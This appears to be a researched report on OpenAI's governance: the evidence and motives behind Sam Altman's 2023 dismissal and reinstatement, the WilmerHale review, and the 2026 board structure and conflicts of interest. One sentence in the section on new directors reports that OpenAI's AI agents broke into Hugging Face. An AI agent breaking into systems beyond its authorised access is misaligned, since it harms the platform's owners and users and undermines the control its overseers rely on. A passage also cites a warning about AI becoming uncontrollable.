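Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI. When Molo cross-examined him at the trial, he acknowledged an indirect stake through an investment by Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he once ran, according to Tech Brew. His lawyers later filed a brief objecting to Molo's line of questioning. Toner and McCauley did not give the stake as a reason for the dismissal, but a director could not have learned of it from Altman's statement that he held no equity.

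#### Safety approvals

The most specific allegation concerns a model's safety review. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need review by the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI had set up with Microsoft. Techyes (2026) reported that she answered "No" when asked whether he was telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer. Sutskever had included the episode in his memo, which identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

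Murati heard Altman's statement directly and repeated it under oath, but she relied on Kwon for what the lawyers had decided. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had heard the story from Murati and had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed one, though at the time he thought he did.

Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, their expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and falsely told others that none was required. He said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion explains why directors would care, but it is not evidence that the events took place. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", which suggests she saw the episode more as a question of trust between executives than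 as a warning about a dangerous product.

### What WilmerHale found

A special committee of OpenAI's new board hired WilmerHale on December 8, 2023, after Altman returned. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the former board's advisers. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the interviews or documents they were based on.

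The findings partly supported the directors. WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to their decision, and that their announcement had accurately described the decision and the reasons for it. It also found that they had expected the dismissal to ease problems within management and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.

WilmerHale was more critical of how the directors had removed Altman. They had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, and without giving him a chance to answer their concerns. This is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" the board had announced. Sutskever later agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters.

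WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", meaning that the board did not have to dismiss him. This does not establish that he had done nothing seriously wrong, and a board may still dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts. In the summary, OpenAI confirmed that the directors believed Altman had not been candid with them, but did not say whether they were right.

OpenAI also reported that concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development had not led to the decision. The 2026 testimony mostly supports this, since Toner and McCauley both stressed honesty and oversight. But those concerns were not entirely separate from safety. One of the disputed statements was about whether a model needed a safety review, and McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. In a text message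 that weekend, Murati told Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". This was her paraphrase, written during the crisis, but it suggests that they linked their distrust of him to the technology he might one day control. Directors who depend on the chief executive to tell them about risks have a safety problem once they stop believing him, even if they have no complaint about any particular model.

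The full findings were not published, so readers cannot test these conclusions against the evidence or judge the review's integrity. Altman was already back as chief executive when the board committee commissioned the review, and a finding that he should have stayed out would have been very awkward for it. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of the committee's members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, but that he was too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

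### How far the witnesses can be trusted

Musk's lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so Altman's dismissal came up mainly as evidence about its leaders. Musk's lawyers chose questions to make Altman look untrustworthy to the jury, while OpenAI's lawyers chose theirs to show that the former board had been careless.

Toner and McCauley lost their seats when Altman returned, which gave them a reason to defend the vote. Altman, who called the removal an "incredible betrayal" in testimony quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, was protecting his reputation and his job. Sutskever's interests were more mixed. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, which gave him some reason to soften his criticism of it. He nevertheless confirmed that he had believed what he wrote in the memo and had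 wanted Altman dismissed, which makes this part of his account more credible. He also admitted the memo's weaknesses, although this reflected poorly on him.

The trial testimony was clearest about Murati's role. She had supplied much of the material against Altman, although she later publicly supported his return and was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding it. Toner said that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. The testimony rules out the theory that the outside directors invented their complaints without any support from inside the company, but it doesn't establish whether Altman lied as often as the memo alleged.

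### What the outside directors could learn on their own

The outside directors, though part-time, could reasonably conclude from their own experience that Altman was not keeping the board informed. They knew when they had learned of a product from social media, and they could compare what he told them at different times. McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behavior.

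The outside directors had much less chance of learning what Altman told his executives. Neither Toner nor McCauley worked at OpenAI, and Sutskever did not often speak with either of them in 2023. He saw McCauley at the company's offices about as often as the board met. Without Murati's screenshots and Sutskever's memo, the directors might have suspected Altman for years without having anything specific to put to him.

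Even with the memo, the directors relied heavily on one person's account. Sutskever said he had "fully believed" what Murati told him. Murati had heard one allegation, about Altman's time at Y Combinator, from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors speak to certain employees, but he did not know whether anyone had. Asked why he had not spoken to others he named, he said it had not occurred to him. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

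WilmerHale's review gives some idea of what a proper inquiry could have uncovered. In three months its lawyers, with the board's authority, examined tens of thousands of documents and questioned the people involved. The former directors had a legal right to see company records, so they could have asked for many of the same documents. But they would have needed employees to produce them, and an employee might have told Altman. He could then have blocked his removal by winning over just one of the four directors.

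If the original bylaws still applied, the four directors could have removed Altman and Brockman from the board, put Altman on leave, and hired lawyers to investigate before deciding whether to dismiss him. Altman would have had no allies left on the board, so he could not have blocked the inquiry with a single vote. He could have answered the allegations, and the directors would have had findings to show employees and investors. Staff might also have rebelled against a suspension, but the directors would have been asking them to wait for an investigation rather than accept an unexplained dismissal.

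The directors needed Murati to vouch for their decision. According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" what it had done. Toner thought Murati was best placed to do that, and complained that Murati had shown no interest in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced the board. The two executives the outside directors had relied on for evidence both signed the letter calling for Altman's return within days.

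## Why was the decision reversed within five days?

The directors who dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023 had the votes to do it, and nobody outside the board could overrule them. But nearly every OpenAI employee then threatened to quit, and Microsoft offered to hire them all. If the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no employees. By Tuesday night, the board had agreed to take Altman back.

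### From Friday to Wednesday

The board told Altman of its decision at about noon on Friday, San Francisco time, and announced it publicly within about an hour. Brockman resigned that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), citing The Information, reports that three researchers did too, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. At a staff meeting, Sutskever defended the decision and denied that it was a hostile takeover.

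Altman spent the weekend at his house in San Francisco organizing his return. The New Yorker later reported that he had help from Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky, communications consultant Chris Lehane, and a legal team. Microsoft and several venture capital firms were also pressing for his reinstatement. On Saturday The Verge reported that the directors were discussing his return. They had agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but a deadline passed without a deal.

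On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive two days earlier, wanted to rehire them both. She, Jason Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, pushed for a new board. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Overnight, Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new AI research team there, joined by Brockman and the researchers who had resigned.

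On Monday OpenAI's employees released a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Confino reported that evening that more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed. Later counts were 745 of 770, or 97%. Sutskever signed too, and publicly apologized for his part in the dismissal. The same day, Reuters reported that some investors were taking legal advice about suing the board.

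Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI posted that it had reached "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return under a new board (quoted in 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*). DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) gives the date as Wednesday, November 22, which it already was in Europe.

### Why almost the whole staff signed

OpenAI paid its employees partly in equity. Because the company was private, they could sell that equity only when an outside investor occasionally offered to buy from staff. When the board dismissed Altman, Thrive Capital was leading one of these sales at a valuation of $86 billion, according to The Information. OpenAI had been valued at $29 billion earlier in the year, so an employee whose stake was worth $1 million then could have expected almost $3 million at the new price.

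The dismissal put that money in doubt. Investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' equity and considering whether to value their own OpenAI stakes at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. The chapter argues that OpenAI had turned its employees and Microsoft into "superstakeholders", who profit when the company grows, as shareholders do, but also supply something it cannot operate without, which most shareholders don't. OpenAI's founders had worked hard to keep shareholders from controlling the board, but then gave equity to people with far more leverage than ordinary shareholders.

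The chapter also explains why fear of losing their jobs did not hold employees back. At most companies, workers who own shares still have reason to prefer stability because a failed gamble could cost them their jobs, but skilled AI developers could find another job quickly.

A mass resignation would have destroyed the value of the shares that employees wanted to protect, so equity alone doesn't explain their threat to leave. The threat made sense if they expected the board to give in, or if they thought their shares would be worth little without Altman. Investors' talk of writing OpenAI down to zero made the second belief more plausible. Thrive completed its purchase in February 2024, after Altman's return, at a valuation of $80 billion.

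Employees also had reasons to sign that were unrelated to money. The board had dismissed a successful chief executive without giving an example of what he had done wrong, then replaced an interim chief the employees knew with one most of them did not. Some may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, others because it was risky not to. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support him. Once most of the staff had signed, anyone who held out could expect an awkward time if Altman came back.

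The number of signatures therefore shows how many employees were willing to back the demand publicly, but not how many would have left. The threat was never tested, and in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* (Altman and Taylor), Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee. The directors had to decide without knowing how many signatories would leave. Even if only a third had done so, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people in a few days.

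CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) called the employees' revolt "informal unionization without the actual union" and suggested that it could embolden workers elsewhere to defy their boards. Few of those workers will have the advantages of OpenAI's employees, who were hard to replace and had a promise of jobs from a company with a nearly unlimited budget.

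### What Microsoft and the other investors could do

Microsoft's offer meant that employees who resigned could keep their colleagues and their chief executive instead of scattering among dozens of employers. Nadella told Bloomberg on Monday that anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI was welcome at Microsoft. Altman later thanked Microsoft's leaders for having been ready to take everyone "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal", which was his return to OpenAI. Having Microsoft as a fallback made his demand much harder to refuse.

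Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power. Months before the crisis, Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. A large part of Microsoft's investment was reportedly in cloud computing credits, so OpenAI would receive much of it only as it used Microsoft's machines. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes Nadella telling a podcast audience on the Monday that "there is no OpenAI without" Microsoft's deep involvement. He did not publicly threaten to withdraw that computing power.

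Nadella had interests of his own in the dispute he was mediating. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, its main supplier and the prospective employer of its staff. Microsoft's share price had fallen on news of the dismissal, which gave him a reason to want a quick settlement. Microsoft could gain from either outcome, since Altman's return would protect its investment and a mass resignation would bring it OpenAI's staff. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, told Confino that the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter".

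The venture capital firms Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and Thrive reportedly sought Altman's return, but they had less power than Microsoft. They could refuse to invest more, and Thrive could abandon the share purchase, which gave employees a reason to side with them. Bloomberg reported that investors had also drawn up a list of possible directors in case the board resigned. It reportedly included Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became the new board's chair.

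A lawsuit was probably the investors' weakest threat. They generally had no standing to enforce the nonprofit directors' duties, and the warnings in their investment agreements would have counted against them. They might have had a claim under one of their contracts with the for-profit companies, but a court would have taken months or years to decide it, and the staff's deadline was only days away.

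### How people without votes defeated people with them

The board had legal power over OpenAI's companies, their property and their contracts, but not over the people and computers that made the companies valuable.

| What OpenAI needed | Who could withhold it | What the board could do in response |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | The employees | Persuade them to stay, or hire others |
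| Computing power | Microsoft | Try to enforce its contract, or look for another supplier |
| New money | Microsoft and other investors | Look for other investors |
| Code and trained models | The board, although Microsoft already had access | Keep them from other companies |
| A lawful change of directors | The board | Refuse to resign |

OpenAI's directors might have had time to solve one of these problems, but they faced the first three at once, and each made the others worse. New investors would not fund the company without its researchers, who would not stay without computing power. Control of the models gave the directors little leverage against Microsoft, which could already use them. The directors could have tried to cut Microsoft off by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI, but few people would have believed them.

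The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies shed their social commitments under market pressure. In their model, a bidder who cares only about profit offers shareholders a high price, and each shareholder sells because one vote will not change the outcome. Boards that fear such a bid start to behave as the bidder would. OpenAI's structure prevented such a takeover, since buying shares could not give a bidder control of the nonprofit. But Microsoft could still hire OpenAI's staff, and its job offer had a similar effect, because each employee could reason that the company would collapse whether or not they stayed.

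The directors could have let that happen. According to Sutskever's deposition, executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her view of the directors' duties is defensible, because the charity existed to make sure that AGI benefited humanity, and a board that could never let the business fail would have had little power over the people running it.

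But employees who left would have kept building AI at Microsoft, whose board answers to shareholders and has no nonprofit above it. OpenAI's directors would have given up what influence they had over the technology without slowing its development. This was a stronger reason to compromise than the loss of the company's value.

### What the board chose to do

The directors made their position worse after Friday by giving no details all weekend. They no longer needed secrecy to protect the vote once Altman and Brockman were off the board, and they could have told employees what had happened.

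CLS Blue Sky Blog suggested that if the directors had publicly cited concerns about the safety of Altman's strategy, their explanation would have addressed the core of OpenAI's mission. They could not honestly have said this, because they had dismissed him over trust and oversight. They could have said that he had not told them ChatGPT was about to launch, or that they doubted what he had said about a safety review. The second example would have pointed to Murati, who had supplied it and was now running the company. They may have kept silent partly to protect her. Without such examples, employees had to decide whether to support a chief executive they knew or trust an accusation they could not assess.

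The directors also had no successor they could rely on. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, Murati championed Altman's return during her two days in charge. The board reportedly offered the job to Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, and Alex Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, but both declined. Dozens of employees announced their resignations when the board appointed Shear.

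A columnist in Business Standard wrote that the board seemed to have given succession little thought. Patricia Lenkov, an executive recruiter, made the same point in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023), saying that a company needs "not only a Plan B but a Plan C as well". A board can hardly interview replacements while keeping a dismissal secret from the chief executive, but it can find out whether its chosen interim chief supports the decision. Murati's actions that weekend suggest that the directors either had not asked her or had misunderstood her answer.

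Shear, who was chief executive for two days, said he would investigate the dismissal, which implied that even he had not yet seen a convincing case for it. After the settlement, Altman praised Shear's "key and constructive role" in reaching it.

The board considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Sutskever testified that the directors discussed the proposal with Anthropic's leaders on Saturday, and that it would have put those leaders in charge of OpenAI. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He said that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined.

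A merger with Anthropic would have given the directors a management team with experience of building frontier models and a public commitment to safety. But OpenAI's employees would have had to work for a competitor, days after their chief executive had lost his job without explanation. Toner had recently praised Anthropic in a published paper, so employees could easily have suspected that she had planned the merger from the start. The proposal seems unlikely to have reduced the number of resignations.

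### What each side got

Nobody could legally force the directors out, so Altman's side needed their signatures. This gave the directors some bargaining power even after Monday's letter. According to The New Yorker, Altman had insisted that every director who had supported his removal resign. He had also reportedly wanted the board to absolve him of wrongdoing, but he got neither demand in full.

- Altman returned as chief executive, and Brockman returned to help run the company. Neither got his board seat back.
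- Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Murati became chief technology officer again.
- D'Angelo stayed on the board. Taylor joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.
- The new board promised an independent review of the events that led to the dismissal.
- Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat. It had reportedly sought a full one.

The departing directors had secured an inquiry into Altman's conduct and a board with no OpenAI executive on it. They had also kept one colleague, D'Angelo, on the board, where he could tell the new directors what the old ones had known. Altman and Taylor at first named all three directors as overseeing the inquiry, but in December Taylor wrote that the committee in charge consisted of Summers and himself, which left D'Angelo out.

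The new board had only three directors, few even by OpenAI's recent standards, so two votes were enough for a majority. Greg Lau, who advises boards, told MacLellan that the board needed people who better understood AI and the debate about where it was heading. Lenkov thought three directors were too few to avoid groupthink, and said the board had to "communicate their unequivocal support for Sam Altman". That advice made sense for a company that had nearly lost its entire staff, but it was hard to reconcile with the promise of an open-minded inquiry into whether Altman had misled the previous board.

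The directors' main gains did not last long. WilmerHale finished its review in March 2024 without a published report, and Altman rejoined the board that month.

### Bad preparation or a hopeless position?

One explanation is that the board acted lawfully but prepared badly, and that a more careful board might have won. The order of events partly supports this. Four people resigned on Friday. The mass letter came only on Monday, after a weekend in which the directors gave staff no evidence, lost the support of Murati, their interim chief executive, and appointed an outsider, Shear, while Altman was negotiating in the building. Microsoft made its offer after the board chose Shear. If the directors had told employees more on Friday and agreed with Murati on what she would say, they might have faced less pressure later.

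*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* speculates that the directors may have misjudged how employees and Microsoft would react because they had no shareholders to answer to and were far removed from the company's daily life. On this view, the independence that allowed them to dismiss Altman also cut them off from people who could have warned them. A director with close ties to Microsoft would probably have known that Microsoft would fight to keep Altman, but might also have told him about the plan.

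The rival explanation is that no board could have held out. The same chapter argues that, if superstakeholders had caused OpenAI to drift toward profit, the directors had "little choice but to acquiesce" because resisting risked destroying the enterprise. Even with better preparation, OpenAI would still have relied on computers it didn't own, and its employees would still have held shares.

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023), published in Harvard Business Review, he drew five lessons and a "dire warning" from the crisis. He warned that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug", and only governments could regulate risks on that scale, as summarized in a report for Board Agenda, *Avoiding AI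 catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'* (Hinks, 2023). According to a review in Jotwell, where scholars review one another's work, Tallarita's article shows that conventional corporate governance is inadequate for AI, and the reversal was a move to keep Altman from taking key staff to Microsoft.

His conclusion about governments does not depend on whether OpenAI's directors could have won in 2023, because even a board that can dismiss its chief executive has no authority over rival companies. The crisis better supports the narrower claim that a board's formal powers are much less effective when the company's staff and main supplier can both leave.

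Toner and McCauley have moved toward the second explanation. In December 2023 Toner described the dismissal as an attempt to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission, which suggests that she expected the company to survive it. In a 2024 article in The Economist, quoted by TIME, she and McCauley wrote that self-regulation would prove "unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives". They had seen that pressure first-hand, but they also had an interest in blaming it, since the alternative was to blame their own planning. OpenAI's new leaders had an interest in blaming careless directors, because that implied that better directors would be enough.

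Evidence from inside the company could help to separate the two explanations:

- **Employees' reasons for signing.** Confidential interviews could establish whether employees would have accepted the dismissal if the board had given examples, and how many intended to leave. If new hires with little equity had been as determined as colleagues with millions of dollars at stake, the share sale would matter less than *Amoral Drift* supposes.
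- **Microsoft's internal discussions.** These would show whether it was ready to hire more than 700 people and to restrict OpenAI's computing power, or was relying on the board to give in first. Either would have been expensive for a company with $13 billion committed to OpenAI.
- **A comparable case.** If a board with a credible successor, a documented case and advance support from its main supplier dismissed the founder of a similar company and still had to take him back, the second explanation would gain a great deal. If it succeeded, the first would.

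On the evidence so far, the board's poor preparation explains why the reversal came so quickly better than why it happened at all. A prepared board could have divided the staff, and might have kept enough of them to negotiate for months instead of days. But OpenAI would still have needed Microsoft's servers throughout, and Altman could have started a rival company with Microsoft's money at any point. To keep him out for good, the directors would have had to persuade either Microsoft or most of the leading researchers that OpenAI was better off without him. They made no serious attempt to persuade either before they fired him.

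## Who sits on OpenAI's boards now, and what can they decide?

OpenAI's nonprofit board grew from the three directors who took charge in November 2023 to eleven by September 2026. The nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025. Nine of its directors also make up the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that runs the business. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. These are strong powers for a charity that owns about a quarter of the company, but most of the people who would have to use them against the company also sit on its board.

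### Eleven directors

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 with three new outside directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo (NTD, *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board of directors amid reshuffle*). Paul Nakasone, Zico Kolter and Adebayo Ogunlesi joined over the next ten months. Simo had left the board by October 2025, after becoming an OpenAI executive. Larry Summers was still listed as a director that month (Neowin, *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission*) but left in November.

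Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, while competition authorities in the United States and Europe were examining its ties to OpenAI. The seat had no vote, so Microsoft lost a source of information but no formal power. None of the directors appointed since then works for Microsoft.

Three directors joined OpenAI's boards in 2026. On July 21 the OpenAI Foundation announced that two bank chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, would join both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, saw their appointments as preparation for a stock-market listing. Also on July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems under human control, joined only the Foundation's board.

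The table's information on business ties comes mainly from two groups of campaigners. Not For Private Gain (2026) published an audit by five people at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, which both work on AI policy. The other source is *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website whose creators wrote to California's attorney general in May 2026 about the board's independence.

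| Director | Joined | Background | On the company's board too? | Business ties named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chairs both boards) | November 2023 | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | March 2024 | OpenAI's chief executive | Yes | Stakes in Helion, Cerebras, Retro Biosciences and others |
| Adam D'Angelo | April 2018 | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Quora's Poe is a large OpenAI customer; stake in Cerebras |
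| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Yes | None |
| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes | None |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Former director of the National Security Agency | Yes | None |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | No | None |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Chief executive of Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
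| David Vélez | July 2026 | Founder and chief executive of Nubank | Yes | Nubank is a customer |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Chief executive of BNY, a bank | Yes | BNY is a customer |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center; adviser to a US government AI body | No | Worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 |

*OpenAI Report Card* counts eleven directors, two of whom sit only on the Foundation's board. That total matches the eight directors listed on OpenAI's structure page before the summer of 2026 plus the three OpenAI has announced since. Not For Private Gain counted ten because it finished its audit before Christiano's appointment.

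D'Angelo is the only remaining director who voted to dismiss Altman. Vélez was a partner at Sequoia Capital, which owns OpenAI shares, before he founded Nubank in 2013.

### What the restructuring gave the Foundation

Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit managed the business through a company it wholly owned. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation run the business instead, while the nonprofit held shares and spent money on health care, education and science. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun reviewing the plan that October. She hired her own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, and in 2025 it agreed.

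The terms are in California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which his office and OpenAI signed that October, and in a parallel statement from Delaware. In return for OpenAI's commitments, the two attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation had 26% of the company at closing, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026. Not For Private Gain estimated that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22% but was worth around $190 billion at the new price.

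The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N, regardless of the size of this stake. These shares give its board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, or weaken the rights of the Class N shares. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any loss of its right to appoint directors.

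Shareholders other than the Foundation also have some power over directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) pointed out that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a director, although these shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, they had 74% of the votes at closing. To remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, holders of about nine-tenths of those shares would have had to vote together, and Microsoft could have blocked them by refusing.

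Even if shareholders managed to remove a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement. Shareholders could therefore punish a director they thought too cautious, but could not fill the seat with their own candidate. The removed director could also stay on the Foundation's board, where shareholders have no vote.

#### The duty to consider only the mission

On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, which directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must weigh. If delaying a model by three months would cost OpenAI $2 billion in sales but make the model harder for criminals to misuse, the directors could not count the $2 billion as a loss to shareholders. If a shareholder sued them for ignoring it, they could point to this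 rule in the company's certificate of incorporation.

Enforcement is not left to stockholders, because California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

OpenAI's view of its mission makes the rule less strict than it sounds. Taylor (2025) argued in *Built to benefit everyone* that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's shares will be worth and the more the Foundation can spend on charity. A director who wants an early release can therefore argue that the revenue will pay for medical research or safer models, without mentioning shareholders.

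The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Not For Private Gain objected that the warrant rewards speed and might bias the Safety and Security Committee when it decides whether to release a model. Directors who sit only on the Foundation's board face the same problem, because the charity they govern becomes richer as the company grows.

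OpenAI also has not explained publicly which questions count as "safety and security". Whoever classifies a question also decides whether the directors may consider money when they answer it. A decision to release a model with dangerous capabilities presumably counts, but a decision to lobby against a safety law might not. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying.

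#### What the nonprofit lost

The restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns, and with them the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps. All shareholders now gain in proportion to the shares they hold. The nonprofit also can no longer end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology by declaring that OpenAI has built AGI.

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in 2026 but had not undone the new structure by September. The Foundation still held its Class N shares and the powers attached to them.

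### Nine people on both boards

OpenAI says it deliberately put the Foundation's directors on the company's board to "avoid fragmented governance" and help the mission and commercial success advance together. Two boards with different members could give executives conflicting instructions. Directors who sit on both boards also see the company's papers as part of their job, so they should know more about the business than the outside directors of 2023 did.

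The drawback is that the overlapping directors must supervise themselves. If the company's board makes a reckless decision, the Foundation's remedy is to replace the directors responsible, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on that board and would be voting on their own work. Not For Private Gain warned that if overlapping directors became loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless".

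The attorneys general required directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers deliver the training. According to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), OpenAI did not answer a request from the news outlet CalMatters for details of any other safeguards for the Foundation's independence.

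#### How much two votes can do

Kolter and Christiano can reverse a vote of the company's board only if it is close. Suppose the company's nine directors vote five to four to release a model, and all nine vote the same way on the Foundation's board. If Kolter and Christiano side with the four, they form a majority of six out of eleven, which could replace the five company directors who voted for release. If the company's board had split six to three, Kolter and Christiano would bring the minority to only five votes and lose.

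Christiano's seat matters when a vote is close. Without him, the Foundation would have ten directors, and Kolter could only turn a five-to-four defeat into a tie. This assumes that both boards decide by simple majority and that every director votes.

Four votes were enough to dismiss Altman in 2023. Dismissing him now would take five votes on the company's board. The Foundation's directors could also force his removal with six votes, by first replacing company directors who refused to act. Either route needs the votes of at least four directors who sit on both boards, so Kolter and Christiano have influence only if several of those directors already agree with them.

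#### Did Christiano's appointment meet the requirement?

Delaware required that, within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, serve only on the Foundation's board. California's version called for the chair and at least one "current" director to serve only on that board. OpenAI had said a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone, which suggests it expected someone to leave the company's board. Instead, it appointed Christiano from outside about six weeks before the deadline.

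*OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, "but just barely". It clearly satisfied Delaware's wording, but "current" in California's version could mean a director already serving when OpenAI signed in October 2025, and Christiano was not. If Bonta's office reads it that way, OpenAI still has to move one of the directors who were serving then off the company's board. Doing that instead of appointing Christiano would also have reduced the number of people on both boards by one, whereas his arrival left it at nine.

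### Directors who do business with OpenAI

The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. An independent director must not be an employee or manager, and the company's board must determine that the director has no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. Altman is the only employee on the company's board, so eight of its nine directors meet the first requirement.

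Not For Private Gain names six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. All six sit on the company's nine-member board, along with Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman. Independent directors are a large majority of that board if business ties don't count, but a minority if they all do. The board itself decides which ties count.

Taylor's and Ogunlesi's ties are more troubling than the ties to BNY and Nubank. Both banks buy OpenAI's products, but neither depends on OpenAI for its survival, and a careful customer might prefer a safer model to one released sooner. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds its product on OpenAI's models, so better models help it directly. Ogunlesi's firm invests in data centers, which earn more as AI companies need more computing power, so an industry-wide slowdown could cost it a great deal.

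#### Cerebras, Helion and Sierra

*OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of "self-dealing" with companies in which its leaders have personal stakes, based on documents that emerged in Musk's lawsuit.

- **Cerebras** makes AI chips. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it about two months after the memorandum. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all owned shares in Cerebras.
- **Helion**, the nuclear fusion company, has been in talks to sell power to OpenAI. Altman's stake in it is worth about $1.7 billion.
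- **Sierra** is run by Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards. OpenAI lists it as a "Frontier Partner".

According to the website, Altman holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. He has said that he owns no equity in OpenAI, so he may gain more from OpenAI's spending than from its earnings. The 2019 conflict rules were based on stakes in OpenAI, so they would not have covered most of these holdings.

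These holdings alone do not show that anyone acted improperly. OpenAI needs chips and electricity, and Cerebras may have offered the best terms. When OpenAI signed the Cerebras contract, its company board had seven members. If Altman and D'Angelo disclosed their shares and abstained, the other five could have approved it properly.

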